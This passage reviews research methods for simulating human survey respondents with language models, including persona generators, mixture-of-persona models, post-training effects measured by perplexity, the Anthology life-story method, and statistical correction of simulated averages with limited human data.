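To simulate a particular group, Hu and colleagues search for personas similar to that group and have a model rewrite them. In one example, a young adult in Penticton, Canada, who starts the day with yoga becomes Alex, a 16-year-old Californian on the school track team. The model invents much of the new persona, although the original came from a real person. For US teenagers, the Wasserstein distance from human answers fell from 0.44 with the full set of personas to 0.29 with the rewritten ones. For East Asia, it fell only from 0.80 to 0.78.

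In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) wanted a population that includes rare people, even if the proportions are wrong, because unusual users often cause the failures that a product test should find. They wrote a program that creates personas in two stages. For customers of a food delivery app, for example, it first places each persona on scales such as budget and dietary preference. A language model then turns each set of positions into a full description.

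An automated search improved the program over 500 rounds without using human answers as a guide. In each round, a language model proposed changes to the code, and the software measured how widely 25 personas' answers spread. The best programs spaced the positions evenly along the scales. They also replaced childhood memories with beliefs and everyday rules for making decisions.

The researchers then compared 100 personas from each method with 1,000 real people on a Big Five test. Coverage is the share of the human range that the personas reach, nearly the same meaning as in the study of persona collapse.

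| Personas | Personas within the human range | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Best evolved program | 98% | 62.9% |
| Program rewritten once by Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 54.1% |
| Nemotron Personas | 100% | 51.5% |
| A name and nothing else | 100% | 28.1% |

A second sample of real people reached 91.1 percent, so the evolved program recovered about two-thirds of what people do. Realism alone is a poor target, because personas with only a name (last row) gave answers that were all realistic but nearly all alike.

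In a product test by Paglieri and colleagues, personas reacted to an app that charges $140 a week for a fixed meal plan. The researchers pooled the distinct complaints from every method. Personas from the evolved program raised 76.9 percent of them, including a lack of space in shared fridges and older customers' need to order by landline. Nemotron Personas raised 70.5 percent, and personas with only a name raised 15.7 percent. The pool contained only complaints from simulated people, so it would miss any problem that none of them noticed. A designer could use such a list to find faults, but not to estimate how many customers each fault affects. The researchers suggest resampling the personas to match any target population, which would require human data.

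### Using several models or components

Another approach replaces the single model with a mixture. In *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation* (2025), Bui, Nguyen and colleagues keep one language model but pair each persona with an example of how that kind of person responds. For each answer, the software draws a pair at random, using probabilities learned from human data:

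P(answer) = Σ πₖ × P(answer | persona k, example k)

Here πₖ is the probability of drawing pair k. The method needs no fine-tuning and aims to match a population's distribution of answers. Because it draws the pair at random, the answer does not represent a particular person.

Dahiya goes further by fine-tuning add-ons for clusters of writers, as mentioned in the introduction. To form the clusters, he trained software to recognise whether two texts have the same author, then assigned each text to the most similar of a set of well-documented writers. He also used a language model to turn passages into survey questions that the passages answered. About 90 percent of the answers on ordered scales were positive, so he included both a positive and a negative wording of each question that had a non-neutral answer.

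The median cluster reached 77.5 percent accuracy on ordered scales and 67.9 percent exact matches on multiple-choice questions. Dahiya calls the first figure state of the art because it is higher than the twins' scores in Twin-2K-500 and the mega-study. But those twins simulated different people answering different questions, so the scores do not show which method is better.

He also does not report an item-mean baseline, so it is unclear how much of the score comes from predicting typical answers. He writes that the weakest clusters do only slightly better than random guessing and that fidelity for the whole population "is still to be shown".

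Using several models to play a population will make it more varied, but the added variety may have nothing to do with the personas. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) separated the effects of model and persona in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*. They simulated a social network with up to 40 accounts, taking the personas from accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They rotated the models between runs so that different models played the same persona, and measured how many comments each account received per post. The table shows the share of the variance in comments explained by model and by persona.

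| Models in the network | Explained by the model | Explained by the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% |

The same persona received 23 percent fewer comments per post when Magistral-Small played it than when gpt-oss-20b did. Software could identify the model from the wording of the posts with 92 percent accuracy, but the persona with only 33 percent.

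The study used no human data, so it does not test fidelity at any level. Comments received are also a different kind of outcome from survey answers. The study does show how mixing models can mislead. Suppose one model answers 40 for everybody and another answers 60. If researchers randomly assign half of the personas to each model, the standard deviation rises from 0 to 10, entirely because of which model each persona got.

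### Life stories for models without post-training

In the University of California, Berkeley dissertation *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) argues that asking an assistant model to play a person is the wrong method. An enormous number of people wrote the pre-training text, so a model learns a mixture of their voices, which post-training then narrows. An assistant told to act as a particular person therefore produces its own version of how that person ought to behave. In Kang's view, many failures that researchers blame on language models in general come from using assistant models.

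To test this, Kang compared models before and after post-training on real conversations. One measure was *perplexity*, which shows how unpredictable a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token)

A perplexity of 13 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. The table shows Kang's results for Reddit conversations, converted to perplexity.

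| Model | People's replies | The model's own replies |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B before post-training | 10.7 | 17.2 |
| Mistral 24B after | 13.4 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3 14B before post-training | 13.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 14B after | 86.0 | 3.3 |

After post-training, both models predicted their own replies better and people's replies worse. The change was extreme for Qwen3, which was also trained in step-by-step reasoning, and mild for Mistral. Another test compared the order in which people and models ask, inform and confirm in a conversation. Most models were closer to people before post-training, but Qwen2.5 14B was closer afterwards. These tests measure how people write in conversation, so they are not evidence that a model can give a particular person's survey answers.

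A model without post-training continues text and does not reliably follow instructions, so the persona has to be a text that it can continue. The Anthology method, which Kang and colleagues first published in 2024, uses life stories:

1. Ask the model "Tell me about yourself" thousands of times and collect about 10,000 stories.
2. Have the model answer demographic questions several times as the narrator of each story, which gives a probability for each trait.
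3. For each real survey respondent, find the story that fits best, and add the respondent's demographics to it.

A story's fit to a respondent is the product of the probabilities that its narrator reports each of the respondent's traits. If the narrator gives an age of 30 to 49 in 80 percent of replies and says they are female in 50 percent, the story scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for a 35-year-old woman.

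Kang tested the method on three Pew Research Center opinion surveys, using six to eight questions from each. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between simulated and human answers. The short biography lists the respondent's demographics in sentences.

| Simulation | Food and medicine | Politics | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, short biography | 0.254 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B, matched life story | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
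| Mixtral 8x22B, short biography | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, matched life story | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| Two random halves of the human sample | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

Kang writes that Anthology consistently does better than the other methods. The table supports this for Llama 3, but with Mixtral the matched stories did worse than a short biography on two of the three surveys. In another version, a model wrote each story to fit a respondent's demographics, which helped Mixtral on the AI survey (0.215) but not on the politics survey (0.378).

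The choice of model mattered more than the life story. On the food and medicine survey, the post-trained version of Llama 3 70B had a distance of 0.462 when given the short biography. Using the model without post-training cut the distance by 0.208, and replacing the biography with a life story cut it by another 0.027. The results therefore support Kang's argument about post-training more strongly than they support using life stories.

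A later version of the method produces longer stories. A model without post-training answers a series of questions from the American Voices Project, which was also the source of the script in the interview study. A second, post-trained model rejects answers that contradict earlier ones or contain stray text such as computer code. The 40,000 stories average about 2,500 tokens, compared with about 470 in the first version.

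Kang used them to simulate how Democrats and Republicans rate each other's morality, intelligence and similar traits. The table shows the gap between the two parties' ratings of Democrats. The last column shows the spread within the parties, calculated by dividing the gap by Cohen's d. This spread is approximate because the gap covers several traits.

| | Gap | Cohen's d | Spread within parties |
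|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.63 | 2.21 | 0.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, list of demographics | 0.69 | 0.62 | 1.11 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, longer life stories | 1.26 | 1.36 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o with notes written by simulated experts | 1.26 | 3.63 | 0.35 |

The last two simulations have the same gap but opposite errors in spread. The GPT-4o simulation, which used the same method as the original interview study, made members of a party about twice as alike as they really are. The simulation using Mixtral without post-training made them somewhat too different. Removing post-training can therefore restore variety, but researchers still have to check whether it adds too much.

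The method cannot restore individual fidelity, because a model invented the stories and only demographics link them to real respondents.

Kang also has a model without post-training write several candidate replies, then has a post-trained model pick one without rewriting it. The chosen replies were nearly as close to human text as replies from the first model alone. This method could keep the variety while removing replies that make no sense in the conversation.

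### Correcting an average with real answers

Researchers can also leave the simulation as it is and correct its estimate. Suppose 10,000 simulated people give an average rating of 60. The researchers ask 100 real people the same question and simulate those 100 as well. The real people average 53 and their simulated copies average 61, so the simulation is 8 points too high. The corrected estimate is 60 − 8 = 52.

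Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested a general version of this correction:

estimate = λ × (average of all simulated answers) + average of (human answer − λ × simulated answer) in the paired sample

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the simulation. With λ = 1 the result is 60 + 53 − 61 = 52, as above. With λ = 0 it is 53, the average of the real answers alone. With λ = 0.25 it is 15 + 53 − 15.25 = 52.75.

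Full correction is not always best, because the 8-point gap comes from only 100 people and is uncertain. If the simulated sample is very large, the variance of the fully corrected estimate is about σ² × (1 + s² − 2rs), the error formula for individual predictions, divided by the number of real people. So, as with individual predictions, the correlation r must be larger than half the spread ratio s. Otherwise, full correction makes the estimate less precise than using the real people's data alone. The best value of λ is about r/s, which would be about a third with the mega-study's spread ratio of 0.63 and correlation of 0.21.

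Krsteski and colleagues tested the method on three questions: how many calories people eat in a day, how their living standard compares with their parents', and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. They used 100 real answers per question, three small open models and GPT-4o mini. The table shows the error as a percentage of the true average, and the change in precision compared with using the real answers alone. The tuned version chooses λ from the data.

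| Simulation method | Error, uncorrected | Error, λ = 1 | Error, tuned λ | Precision, λ = 1 | Precision, tuned λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 55.6% | 11.2% | 4.3% | −32% | +4.0% |
| Persona written from earlier answers | 50.8% | 9.3% | 5.4% | −36% | +6.9% |
| Fine-tuned on earlier answers | 34.7% | 7.3% | 2.8% | −37% | +1.7% |
| Fine-tuned on other surveys | 86.2% | 19.1% | 3.5% | −43% | +1.3% |

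The correction removed most of the error. But the tuned λ averaged only 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05 on the three questions, so the estimates relied mainly on the 100 real answers. A gain of 4 percent means that 100 real answers were as useful as 104. The largest gain, 14 percent, was for personas on the calorie question. If a researcher can survey 100 people, adding the simulation improves the estimate of the average only a little.

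The correction repairs an average by shifting every simulated answer by the same amount. If the simulation gives Anna 64 and Ben 56, the corrected answers might be 56 and 48. Anna is still 8 points above Ben, even if her real answer is 40 and his is 64. The spread ratio and the correlation across people do not change either. Krsteski and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not solve the problem of simulating individuals and that the simulated answers themselves remain biased.

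Applying the same correction to every subgroup can make some estimates worse. Suppose the simulation is 14 points too high for men and 2 points too high for women, with equal numbers of each. Subtracting the average gap of 8 points leaves the estimate 6 points too high for men and 6 points too low for women. On the calorie question, the error fell for six of seven subgroups but rose for women, from 4.6 to 7.3 percent. Correcting each subgroup separately would avoid this, but would require enough real respondents in each one.

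### Spending a limited number of human answers

Researchers can also fine-tune the model on real answers. They can't reuse those answers for the correction, because the model would look more accurate on them than on new ones. With 1,000 real answers to the calorie question, Krsteski and colleagues found the smallest error when they used 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for the correction. Using 800 for fine-tuning gave the largest gain in precision, but with high uncertainty and a larger error.

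They recommend using most of the answers for the correction if the goal is an average, and fine-tuning on the available answers instead if researchers want a model that can answer follow-up questions. The fine-tuning advice needs to be tested on individuals, because fine-tuning widened the spread of the mega-study's twins but lost much of what distinguished one person from another. Further training on role-play also narrowed simulated populations in the study of persona collapse.

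### Simulation as a pilot study

Supporters of simulation increasingly recommend it as preparation for research with people. Kang puts the cost of recruiting participants online at $18 to $61 per hour and the cost of a simulated person at about two cents. At that price, researchers can try many versions of a question and take the promising ones to real people. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that simulations are already suitable for pilot and exploratory studies. They regard the remaining problems as solvable, including low diversity, bias, and errors that people would not make.

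Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, are more sceptical. They reviewed simulations in which language models control simulated people who interact, and found that many researchers judged their results only by whether they seemed believable. Agent-based models were already hard to check against real data, and Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models may make this harder, because it is hard to trace why a simulated person acted as it did. Their criticism applies most strongly to simulations that claim to explain society, and less to pilot studies whose results are then checked through research with people.

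Following a simulated pilot with a study of real customers catches only some of the pilot's errors. The study will reveal when people dislike an idea that did well in the pilot, but it won't test an idea that the company dropped because of the pilot, even if a minority of customers would have loved it. Simulations that leave out unusual people make it more likely that a company will drop such ideas.

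Low variety also leads researchers to underestimate how many people the later study needs, because the number required to detect a given difference grows in proportion to the variance of their answers. At a spread ratio of 0.63, the simulated variance is 0.63², or about 40 percent, of the real one, so a researcher who used it to plan an experiment would recruit only about 40 participants for every 100 needed. Simulated people are safer for finding confusing questions and possible objections, as in the test of the meal plan, than for choosing a sample size or rejecting an idea.
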